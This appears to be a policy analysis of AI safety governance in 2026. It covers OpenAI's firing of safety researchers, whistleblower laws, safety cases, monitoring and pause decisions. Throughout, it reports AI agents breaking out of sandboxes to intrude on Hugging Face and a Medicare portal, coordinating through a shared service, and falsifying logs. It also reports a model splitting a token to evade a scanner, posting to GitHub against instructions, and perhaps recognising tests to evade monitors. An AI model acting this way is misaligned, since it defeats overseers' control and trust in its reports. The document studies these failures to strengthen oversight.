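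Employees still at OpenAI could lose their jobs, and outsiders can't easily check the reasons for a dismissal. In April 2024 the company fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In January 2026 it fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies.

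### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI fired three more safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026. The date comes from Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The Wall Street Journal first reported the firings that same day, and Korbak wrote on 8 October that they had happened "last week", which is consistent with that date. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion.

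The dismissals followed a leak investigation. In September, The Information reported that Astra used a design that made its reasoning harder for people to read, which would weaken chain-of-thought monitoring. OpenAI suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article.

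The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces the company's fullest statement, from 9 October. OpenAI said the three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that it had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what they had described. It denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns. According to Exame's *OpenAI demitiu pesquisadores após investigar chats no Signal, diz jornal* (2026), OpenAI later told the Journal that it had not authorised the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

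The researchers deny leaking secrets, and so does Greenblatt. In an open letter on 8 October, described in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they wrote that they had talked to outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite". Korbak says OpenAI put nothing in writing and told him only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job. He believes the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations.

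The podcast host Rob Wiblin thinks the stated reasons for the firings were probably a pretext, because they were weak and differed from person to person. Neither the differences nor OpenAI's refusal to give details is strong evidence, since three people can break the same policy in different ways and employers often keep such matters private. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, also distrusts the company but concedes that "mishandling" could mean anything from a pretext to something no employer could overlook. The leak investigation may also have been genuine, but OpenAI may have suspected these three partly because they were outspoken.

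OpenAI has not said what information the employees mishandled or which written rule they broke. It is also unclear whether other employees used Signal with outside researchers and kept their jobs. If they did, the policy would look like an excuse. The deleted messages might have settled part of the dispute. Disappearing messages protect secrets if someone steals a phone, but they also destroy evidence that could clear the sender.

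Nobody has established whether any law protected the three. SB 53 bans retaliation against employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably describes these researchers. It protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate, so it would not cover disclosures to METR or Greenblatt. Korbak's warnings inside OpenAI have a better claim to protection, if he had reasonable cause to believe that the loss of monitoring created a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Even then, OpenAI could defend the dismissal by proving that it would have fired him anyway for mishandling information.

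Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may discourage other employees from raising concerns. Wang fears that staff will be too afraid to tell outside auditors what is really happening, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with such organisations. Employees have less to fear from sharing information if they know in advance what is off limits. Anthropic set a clearer rule in October, when it agreed to give METR's staff access similar to an employee's. It told its own employees to share information with them, except in certain categories such as model architectures.

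### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in the same week and explained why in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. He had worked there for three and a half years, overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches and led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework. Under OpenAI's exit terms of early 2024, he could have lost his equity for publishing an essay like this.

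Robinson argued that OpenAI's main problem was its culture, not a missing rule. He described "perpetual sprints" towards each launch and a reliance on iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, finding out what goes wrong and improving it. He said this approach "guarantees periodic failures", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one person's mistake does not cause a disaster. As far as he knew, none of his colleagues at OpenAI had ever worked on making aircraft or reactors safe. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

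Some people who know the company agreed with him, including OpenAI's Joshua Achiam, whom Mowshowitz quotes as calling the core of the criticism "substantial and correct". Another OpenAI employee, who posts as roon, defended iterative deployment as a great success and argued that if AI has become too dangerous for this approach, people will have learned that from using it. This is a fair defence of the early releases, whose failures did limited damage, but a poor one for systems whose first serious failure could be catastrophic.

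The warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion support Robinson, because people at OpenAI received them and let the work go on. A better reporting channel would have helped only if whoever received the warnings had also been willing to delay a launch.

The comparison with nuclear power is limited because an AI agent that learns to get past one barrier may use the same trick on another. Two barriers that each fail once in 100 attempts will both fail only once in 10,000 if their failures are independent, but more often if the same trick works on both. Engineers also understand how a reactor fails far better than anyone understands how an AI agent might. Robinson accepts this and thinks companies need new science before they build much more capable models.

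### How a reporting channel works

Suppose an engineer on the OpenAI team that discovered the agents' notes and forbidden internet access in May 2026 had reported them through a well-designed channel on 27 May.

The person handling reports would first record what the engineer saw, when it happened and whether it was still going on. The engineer would not have to name a law the company had broken. Because the agents might still be online, the handler would mark the report as urgent and acknowledge it the same day.

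The engineer could use a mailbox that allows anonymous replies. This protection is weak if only five people knew about the notes. The handler could therefore request the relevant logs under a routine pretext, such as a scheduled security review, so managers would not know anyone had complained.

Someone who does not answer to the head of the training run would then assess the report. This person needs access to the logs and the authority to have the work paused. If the report accuses an executive, it should go to independent board members.

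The channel also needs deadlines, and an urgent report needs short ones. The EU Whistleblower Directive, a 2019 law, requires companies with at least 50 workers to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months after that. If OpenAI had used all the time those rules allow, the engineer would have heard back by 3 September, almost eight weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face began. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to run an anonymous channel with monthly updates, so the first update would have come around 27 June. (National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes the duty to have a channel as applying to all frontier developers, but the statute limits it to large ones.)

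Feedback to an engineer who reports a safety concern should include what the assessor found and what the company did about it. An engineer who hears nothing may assume the company ignored the report, and may then go to a journalist or not report the next problem.

If the company misses its deadline or rejects the concern without a good reason, the engineer should be able to go to a regulator. The engineer also needs a remedy if the company retaliates, such as getting the job back, compensation for lost pay, or a court order that stops a dismissal while the case continues. The burden of proof matters because employers rarely write down that they fired someone for complaining. Under the Directive, once a worker shows that they made a protected report and then suffered harm at work, the employer must prove that it acted for other reasons.

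### Who and what the laws protect

US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. He tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). He and Senator Chris Coons have also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

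| | SB 53 (California) | EU Whistleblower Directive and AI Office tool | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former workers, job applicants, contractors, suppliers' staff and others with a work connection | Current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies |
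| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's frontier AI law | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, and of the AI Act since August 2026 | Breaches of federal law on AI, security weaknesses, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
| Whom they can tell | The attorney general, federal authorities, a manager or a colleague who can investigate | The company, a national authority or the AI Office; the public in limited cases | The company or the government |
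| Protection against retaliation | Workers can sue and ask for an injunction | The employer must prove that it had other reasons | Workers have six years to bring a claim, and companies cannot force them into private arbitration |

The AI Office's whistleblower tool only lets workers send a report; their legal protection comes from the Directive, as each member state has written it into national law. The Directive protects workers who disclose information publicly if, for example, they have already reported to an authority that failed to act in time, or reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public.

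SB 53 covers the fewest people. Engineers who work on products and contractors who review flagged conversations probably don't count as covered employees, even though they may see a danger before the safety team does.

### A danger that breaks no law

Suppose a product engineer in California finds that a chatbot update sometimes encourages people with psychosis to stop taking their medication. The update did this in six of 2,000 simulated conversations. The company expects 10,000 such conversations a month, which would produce about 30 failures at the same rate. If one in ten of those failures seriously harms someone, that is about 36 people a year. Managers see these figures and release the update anyway, and no law forbids it.

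SB 53 would not protect the engineer, whose job does not include responsibility for critical safety incidents. It probably would not protect a member of the safety team either, because a catastrophic risk must threaten more than 50 people in a single incident. The chatbot harms people one at a time, so even 500 injuries a year would not meet that threshold.

Under the EU Directive, the engineer would need reasonable grounds to believe that the company had broken EU law or defeated its purpose. If the chatbot's model had systemic risk, the engineer could perhaps argue that the company had neglected its duty to assess and reduce that risk. The engineer would still be protected if reasonably mistaken, but would have to judge a difficult legal question before speaking.

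The federal bill fits best because the engineer has test results that identify a specific danger to a specific group, and the company knew about them and did not respond. A general fear that AI might harm people would probably not be specific enough. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the "substantial and specific" standard has applied to federal employees for decades, and that courts have not taken it to require a catastrophe.

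The result could be different in California if the company had promised in its published safety framework to delay any model that failed this test, because the release might then break SB 53. A member of the safety team could then report the broken promise with protection, although the danger to patients would be the same.

### Secrecy, mistakes and the public's need to know

AI companies have good reasons to keep model designs and security flaws secret, and spying is a real possibility. A few weeks before the dismissals, police arrested a man for allegedly bugging an OpenAI meeting room. Some leaked information could endanger the public, so a company that never investigated leaks would be careless.

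Employees can often warn of a danger without revealing as much technical detail as the company fears. An employee worried about a new design could tell a regulator that monitors can now read only half of a model's reasoning, without explaining how the design works. If the regulator needs technical details to check the claim, it can get them under confidentiality rules. The public usually needs to know that a danger exists and what the company is doing about it. This is a good reason to protect reports to regulators broadly, and to protect public disclosures mainly when regulators fail to act or the danger is too urgent to wait for them.

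Some reports will be mistaken. An employee may have seen only part of the evidence, or may resent a colleague. Suppose that a company gets 100 internal reports a year, that 90 of them turn out to be wrong and that each takes three working days to assess. Assessing them all takes 300 working days, which is less than two full-time employees work in a year. That is worthwhile if even one of the other ten reports concerns a serious danger. A false public accusation does more damage than a false internal report, so it makes sense to ask for stronger evidence before someone goes to the press. The law should still protect people who make honest mistakes, though not those who knowingly lie, because few people will report a danger if they have to be certain first.

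### What a low number of reports means

A company that receives few reports may be safe, or its employees may be afraid. If one company has five serious problems and employees report 80% of them, it gets four reports. If another has 40 problems and employees report 10%, it also gets four. A regulator that compared only the number of reports would think the two were equally safe.

The company can tell them apart by starting from problems it found in some other way. If monitoring uncovers 20 incidents, and records show that employees had seen ten of them but reported only one, most of the staff who notice problems are keeping quiet. The company can then ask why in an anonymous survey. It can also check whether people who made reports a year ago still work there, and whether they have been promoted as often as their colleagues.

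If reports at OpenAI fell sharply after October 2026 while its automated monitors raised as many alarms as before, fear would be the more likely explanation. Open dissent is weaker evidence of whether employees feel safe reporting concerns, because signing a petition with hundreds of colleagues is much safer than being the only person to report a particular manager's decision. The dismissed researchers say that nearly 400 OpenAI employees signed a petition in July for an industry-wide slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. That suggests many staff felt able to disagree in public.

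## How the cases compare and how the evidence can be combined

In several of these cases, someone at the company noticed a problem well before the worst of the harm, but the warning did not lead to action in time.

| Case | First warning | Who had it | Who could act | Delay | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's sepsis alarm | The Michigan study of 2021 | Outside researchers | Epic and the hospitals using the alarm | About three years from first release to study | Detection |
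| Flattering ChatGPT update | Testers' unease before the release of 24 April 2025 | Model designers at OpenAI | OpenAI's managers | Five days from release to full rollback | Decision |
| GTG-1002 espionage | Suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 | Anthropic | Anthropic and the targets | Unknown before detection; two months until the public heard | Disclosure, in part |
| Tumbler Ridge shooting | Violent writing in June 2025 | OpenAI's reviewers | OpenAI's leaders, then the police | Eight months, until after the attack | Decision |
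| Hugging Face intrusion | Agents' notes and internet access, around 26 May 2026 | A team at OpenAI | Whoever ran the training | 55 days until OpenAI linked its agents to the attack | Escalation and decision |
| Medicare portal break-in | OpenAI's record of it, by 12 August 2026 | OpenAI's security team | Services Australia | 54 days until the record, then 34 until the portal went offline | Detection and disclosure |
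| Planted commands in Claude Code | The approval prompt | The tester | The tester | None | Detection, in 86% of sessions |
| Dismissed OpenAI researchers | Korbak's warnings about monitoring, before October 2026 | Korbak | OpenAI's leaders | Unknown | Disputed |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor test results before a planned October release | OpenAI's safety staff | OpenAI's managers | None | Nothing |

The table can't show how common each kind of failure is. These cases became public because something went wrong or because a company chose to publish, and warnings that people handle well rarely attract attention. Six of the nine cases also come from one company, OpenAI.

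### Detecting, escalating, deciding and disclosing

Detection fails when nobody recognises the danger, even if they have the evidence, as Anthropic's testers did. Escalation fails when someone recognises the danger but the warning never reaches a person with authority. Decision-making fails when that person knows enough to act but doesn't. Disclosure fails when people outside the company learn of the danger too late to protect themselves.

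A company that misidentifies the failure will probably spend money on the wrong remedy. Better monitors would not have changed the decision on 27 June, because OpenAI's responders already knew that agents were using Artifactory as a message board. They needed a rule requiring them to stop. In the Medicare case, a stricter rule about stopping would not have helped for the first 54 days, because nobody at OpenAI had noticed the break-in.

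Some of these labels are debatable. Tumbler Ridge counts as a failed decision because OpenAI's employees took the case to its leaders. But the police never had the chance to make their own decision, so someone in the town could reasonably call it a failure of disclosure.

OpenAI has since become much faster at detecting incidents. Playtech.ro's *OpenAI publică noi incidente cu AI care a încercat să ocolească regulile* reports that on 20 September 2026, OpenAI took about 15 minutes to flag a training agent that had contacted an outside chatbot, but the run stopped only after about two and a half hours.

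In November, OpenAI announced that it could stop a model's output in research systems within 35 seconds of an order (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). A faster switch shortens only the time after someone gives the order, so it would have saved little if staff spent most of those two and a half hours deciding what to do. OpenAI's other new measure is probably more useful in such a case, because it halts the work automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

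### What a safety case contains

A safety case sets out the reasoning behind a decision so that people can see which facts would overturn it. It applies only in a given context, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan's *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). For example, a model may be safe only while it has no internet access.

OpenAI has not published a safety case for the hacking evaluation that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. A hypothetical one might have looked like this.

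| Part | What it does | Hypothetical case for the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | States what is safe and under what conditions | Running these exercises will not harm anyone outside OpenAI |
| Argument | Connects the evidence to the claim | Agents may try anything inside the sandbox, but they can't get out |
| Evidence | Supports the argument | Security staff tried to break out and failed |
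| Assumptions | State what must be true for the argument to work | Artifactory gives agents no route to the internet, and agents work alone |
| Reopening conditions | State what would force a new decision | Any sign that an agent has left the sandbox or contacted another agent |

OpenAI's staff had seen evidence against both assumptions by about 26 May. The case would have failed before the July break-in, but only if its author had asked the team that had this evidence. Writing the assumptions down at least makes someone responsible for checking them.

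According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), the argument in a safety case is usually one of three: the model lacks the dangerous capability (inability), safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had it (control), or the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful (alignment). OpenAI could no longer use an inability argument for cyberattacks once Astra had reached the Critical level. It had to rely on safeguards and on evidence about the model's behaviour, and the behavioural evidence is weaker if the model can tell when it is being tested.

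*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. OpenAI adopted part of this idea on 28 September 2026 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings complexity that engineers in aviation or nuclear power do not face.

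The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misbehaviour. Several of them would have helped in July:

- OpenAI recommends storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, which would have reduced METR's problem with falsified records.
- A priority alert would page someone on call and automatically pause the affected run.
- Staff would record dissents in a pre-mortem, an exercise in which people imagine that a project has failed and explain why.
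- The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would approve the work, so there would be named people to hold responsible.

The first two items come from The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, which also notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or public release. The other two come from the outline in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Mowshowitz thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement, but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. A company can follow every guideline without explaining why the guidelines are enough.

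He also wants an attempt to count as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it. This would make a safety case more sensitive to unfavourable evidence. If an agent tries to leave its sandbox and fails, the attempt shows that the sandbox works but weakens any claim that the agent would not try.

By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and another before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company's Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, under the oversight of a board committee. The word "may" leaves it unclear which decisions the group must review.

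A developer that writes a safety case for its own product has an obvious reason to overlook contrary evidence, so outsiders need to test it. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, to examine models during training and internal use. Apollo will send a team of six for four months to test four claims, listed in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

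- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The last claim supports the third. If monitors can't detect such reasoning, a clean record from internal use may mean only that nobody noticed.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can tell readers so. These terms are better than letting OpenAI veto findings, but Mowshowitz points out that they fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

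Anthropic's 2025 policy called for an "affirmative case" that identified the most pressing risks from models with misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels (quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, 2025). Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now uses documents called Risk Reports. These will be most useful if they specify what evidence would change the company's conclusion.

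### How specific are developers' promises?

A company uses a safety case to argue that a risk is acceptable, so it first has to define "acceptable". Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of 12 developers against 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found that most of the developers had not clearly defined acceptable risk.

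Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and it was often unclear who had the final say. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail a role similar to a risk executive's.

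The study checked whether a promise appeared in a document, not whether it was any good or whether the company kept it, so these scores do not measure how safe the companies were. Scoring also involves judgement, and the criteria come from a framework that one of the study's co-authors had helped to develop. Low scores are unsurprising in a field this young, but unsolved technical problems cannot fully explain them, because a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

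It is hard to tell whether a company has kept a vague promise. "We may consider a pause if risks become severe" is compatible with almost any decision. An employee or auditor can check a more specific promise, such as "We will pause if an agent reaches the internet without permission, until the head of safety approves a restart."

### Updating on a passed test and a later alert

Managers also need a way to combine a good test result with a bad sign from monitoring. Suppose 10% of models like the one they are considering are dangerous, and their test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones.

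Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. The test passes 20 of the dangerous ones and 810 of the safe ones. The chance that a model is dangerous after passing is therefore

20 / (20 + 810) ≈ 2.4%.

The company releases the model, and monitoring then raises an alert. Alerts of this kind occur in 70% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones, regardless of how the models did in the test. Among the 830 that passed, 14 dangerous models and about 40 safe ones would set it off. The chance that the model is dangerous rises to

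14 / (14 + 40.5) ≈ 26%.

Both the test result and the alert affect the estimate. Without the test result, the chance after the alert would have been 61%. Managers who dismissed the alert because the model had passed the test would be acting as though the chance were still 2.4%.

The company may still be right to pause the model even though it is probably safe. If leaving a dangerous model in use is 20 times as bad as pausing a safe one, a pause is worthwhile when the chance of danger is above 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. On that assumption, the company was right to release the model when the chance of danger was 2.4%, and would be right to pause it at 26%.

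Staff investigate during the pause. If their investigation would find a problem in 90% of dangerous models and falsely report a problem in 10% of safe ones, a clean result lowers the chance that the model is dangerous to 3.7%. That is low enough to resume, though still higher than before the alert.

The result assumes that the test and the alert are independent. But a model that passed because it recognised the test may also be good at avoiding the monitor. If only 30% of the dangerous models that pass would set off the alert, an alert raises the chance that the model is dangerous to just 13%. If there is no alert, that chance falls only to 1.8%, compared with 0.8% if the test and the alert are independent.

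The starting figure of 10% is also hard to justify, because nobody has 1,000 comparable models to count. If it were 1%, the alert would raise the chance to only about 3%, and the company could leave the model running. If it were 30%, the chance would still be 8.7% after a pass, which is too high for an unrestricted release. No formula can settle which starting figure is right, but two managers who disagree can use the calculation to see whether they disagree about the evidence or about how dangerous they thought the model was beforehand.

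### Three safeguards with a shared weakness

The same assumption of independence can make a set of safeguards look much stronger than it is. Suppose that a model's harmful actions have to get past three safeguards, which miss 20%, 30% and 50% of them. If the safeguards fail independently, the share that gets through all three is

0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 3%.

Now suppose that in 10% of cases a common cause defeats all three at once. The share becomes

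0.1 + 0.9 × 0.03 = 12.7%.

Most of the harmful actions that now get through do so because of the common cause. Adding a fourth safeguard that shares this weakness, and otherwise misses half of what reaches it, would lower the total only to about 11.4%. Halving the common cause would lower it to about 7.9%. Adding a fourth safeguard that misses half of what reaches it but is unaffected by the common cause would lower it to about 6.4%.

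The calculation still supports the defence in depth that Bengio and colleagues describe, since each safeguard alone misses at least 20%. But a company can't estimate the benefit of combining safeguards by multiplying their miss rates unless it has looked for causes that would make them fail together.

The Hugging Face intrusion had at least one common cause of failure. Artifactory, a flawed service, undermined two of OpenAI's protections by giving agents both a way to communicate and a route out of the sandbox. Unreadable reasoning is another possible common cause, since it could weaken monitoring in research, internal use and public release at the same time.

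Lu warns that several AI supervisors may rely on the same incorrect information or overlook the same risks, so their agreement does not establish safety. If a company uses three copies of one model as monitors, and an agent has falsified the log they all read, the company in effect has one monitor. It would gain more from a monitor that reads a separate record, such as network traffic, than from the extra copies.

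### When to release, restrict, pause and resume

The cases and calculations suggest that pausing should be easy and restarting harder. OpenAI did the opposite in the weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion.

| Decision | When it is justified | Who can order it | What reopens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | The model has passed its tests, the safeguards have no known common weakness, and the remaining risk is below a limit set in advance (2.4% against 4.8% in the example) | Named senior staff, after hearing dissenting views | An alert, an incident, new tools or permissions, or a reason to distrust the tests |
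| Restriction | The danger comes from particular users, features or uses | Safety staff on call | Misuse continues by another route, or the danger turns out to be wider |
| Pause | Staff can't explain a serious alert in time, or an agent has gone beyond its limits | Anyone on call, or an automatic system | An investigation has found the cause, or has found nothing and lowered the risk enough |
| Resumption | Staff have repaired the fault and tested the repair, or the risk is back below the limit (3.7% in the example) | Senior staff who have read the investigation | The same behaviour returns, or monitoring stops working |

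A company can restrict a model by blocking certain users, limiting how often people can use it, disabling a feature or forbidding particular uses, with a full shutdown as a last resort (Tech Policy Press, 2024). In the example, a restriction that removed 90% of the possible harm would raise the break-even chance from 4.8% to 33%, so the company could keep a restricted version running when the chance is 26%. But it would first have to know which feature caused the danger, and it often won't know that right after an alert.

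The conditions for reopening a decision should include changes in what a company knows about its model as well as incidents. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face intrusion and early evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level as background to the restrictions the company announced in August. Losing the ability to monitor a model adequately should also be enough. Lu would stop a test if it could affect real systems, exceeded its agreed limits or could no longer be monitored adequately.

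Lu recommends checking the configuration before a restart, along with any saved instructions or shared memory that the agents will use again. In early July, this check would probably have included the agents' old message board.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more careful restart. Employees had been testing a model that could work for very long periods. In one task, the company told it to post its results only to Slack, but the exercise's instructions mentioned GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and then posted the results to GitHub. In another task, a scanner blocked it for using a password-like token, so it split the token in two and reassembled it later.

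OpenAI cut off access and built new tests from these failures. It also added a monitor that examines a whole sequence of actions, because each step could look harmless alone. Staff then replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity, and it then restored limited access.

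This is a good model for a resumption, but the evidence was thin. OpenAI gave no counts, and its low-severity cases included a command that would have killed every program the model had permission to stop on one system if it had not timed out. OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the day it concluded that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face. The repaired safeguards were for internal use, but those agents had been running in an evaluation. A decision to resume should therefore specify which activities it covers.

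### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case here in which tests stopped a launch. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the model's planned October release because it had done worse than GPT-6 Astra on honesty about its actions and on asking permission. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model also sometimes used outside tools when doing so might have been unsafe.

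The process worked as it should. Researchers ran the tests and raised concerns with people who had authority, and those people acted before the model was released. OpenAI also told the public why. The test results were bad in this case, which made a delay much easier to defend to colleagues who wanted to launch than it would have been for the flattering ChatGPT update, when experts were uneasy but the results were good.

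OpenAI also gave up less by cancelling the model than it might have. GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than a month, so OpenAI still had a strong product to sell, and it hoped to train later models from the same base. Altman described the cancellation as part of the "normal course" of business, since users would not have liked the model. A harder test would be whether to cancel a dangerous model that would be very popular, when a competitor was about to overtake OpenAI.

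A company can compare a model with its predecessor without anyone having to agree on an absolute limit. But the comparison can't show that either model is safe. If the first model in a series were too deceptive, every later one could pass by being slightly less deceptive than the one before. A company therefore also needs an absolute limit and a test for faults that neither model has shown before.

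### Costs, false alarms and competition

OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Stricter security also added significant costs and delays to its research. A company can reduce these costs by monitoring only its riskiest work, but it first has to know which work is riskiest. OpenAI had not monitored the reasoning of the agents in its July hacking evaluation.

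False alarms are a more persistent problem. In the example, about three-quarters of the alerts come from safe models. If each alert stopped a whole product for two weeks, managers would soon look for reasons to ignore them. It helps to start with a small response, such as automatically pausing one training run for an hour while staff check the alert, and to stop everything only if they confirm a problem. OpenAI wants its live monitoring to miss few real problems, so it will need enough reviewers to handle the extra false alarms.

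Competition makes all these sacrifices harder to accept. A company that pauses bears the whole burden, while people outside it get much of the benefit. OpenAI complains that it stopped training its most capable models without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Anthropic also delayed initial training of new models by six weeks, which it says was unrelated to any safety incident. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies judged risk partly by comparison with competitors, so if one company lowered its standards, the others could use that to justify lowering theirs.

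A company can partly protect a decision from this pressure by setting its limits before it sees the results and by giving a veto to someone whose pay and reputation do not depend on the launch date. It can't do much about a competitor that refuses to wait.

OpenAI therefore proposed common standards around the end of November 2026. Before a model crossed an agreed level of capability, its developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. For the first level, the criteria would focus on whether people could still monitor the model. This resembles a safety case that every company would have to make, but OpenAI left open who would enforce it.

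The proposal also needs a measure of capability that works across companies. OpenAI suggests combining other tests with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders can't check them. A company could therefore cross the agreed level without its competitors or a regulator being able to tell.
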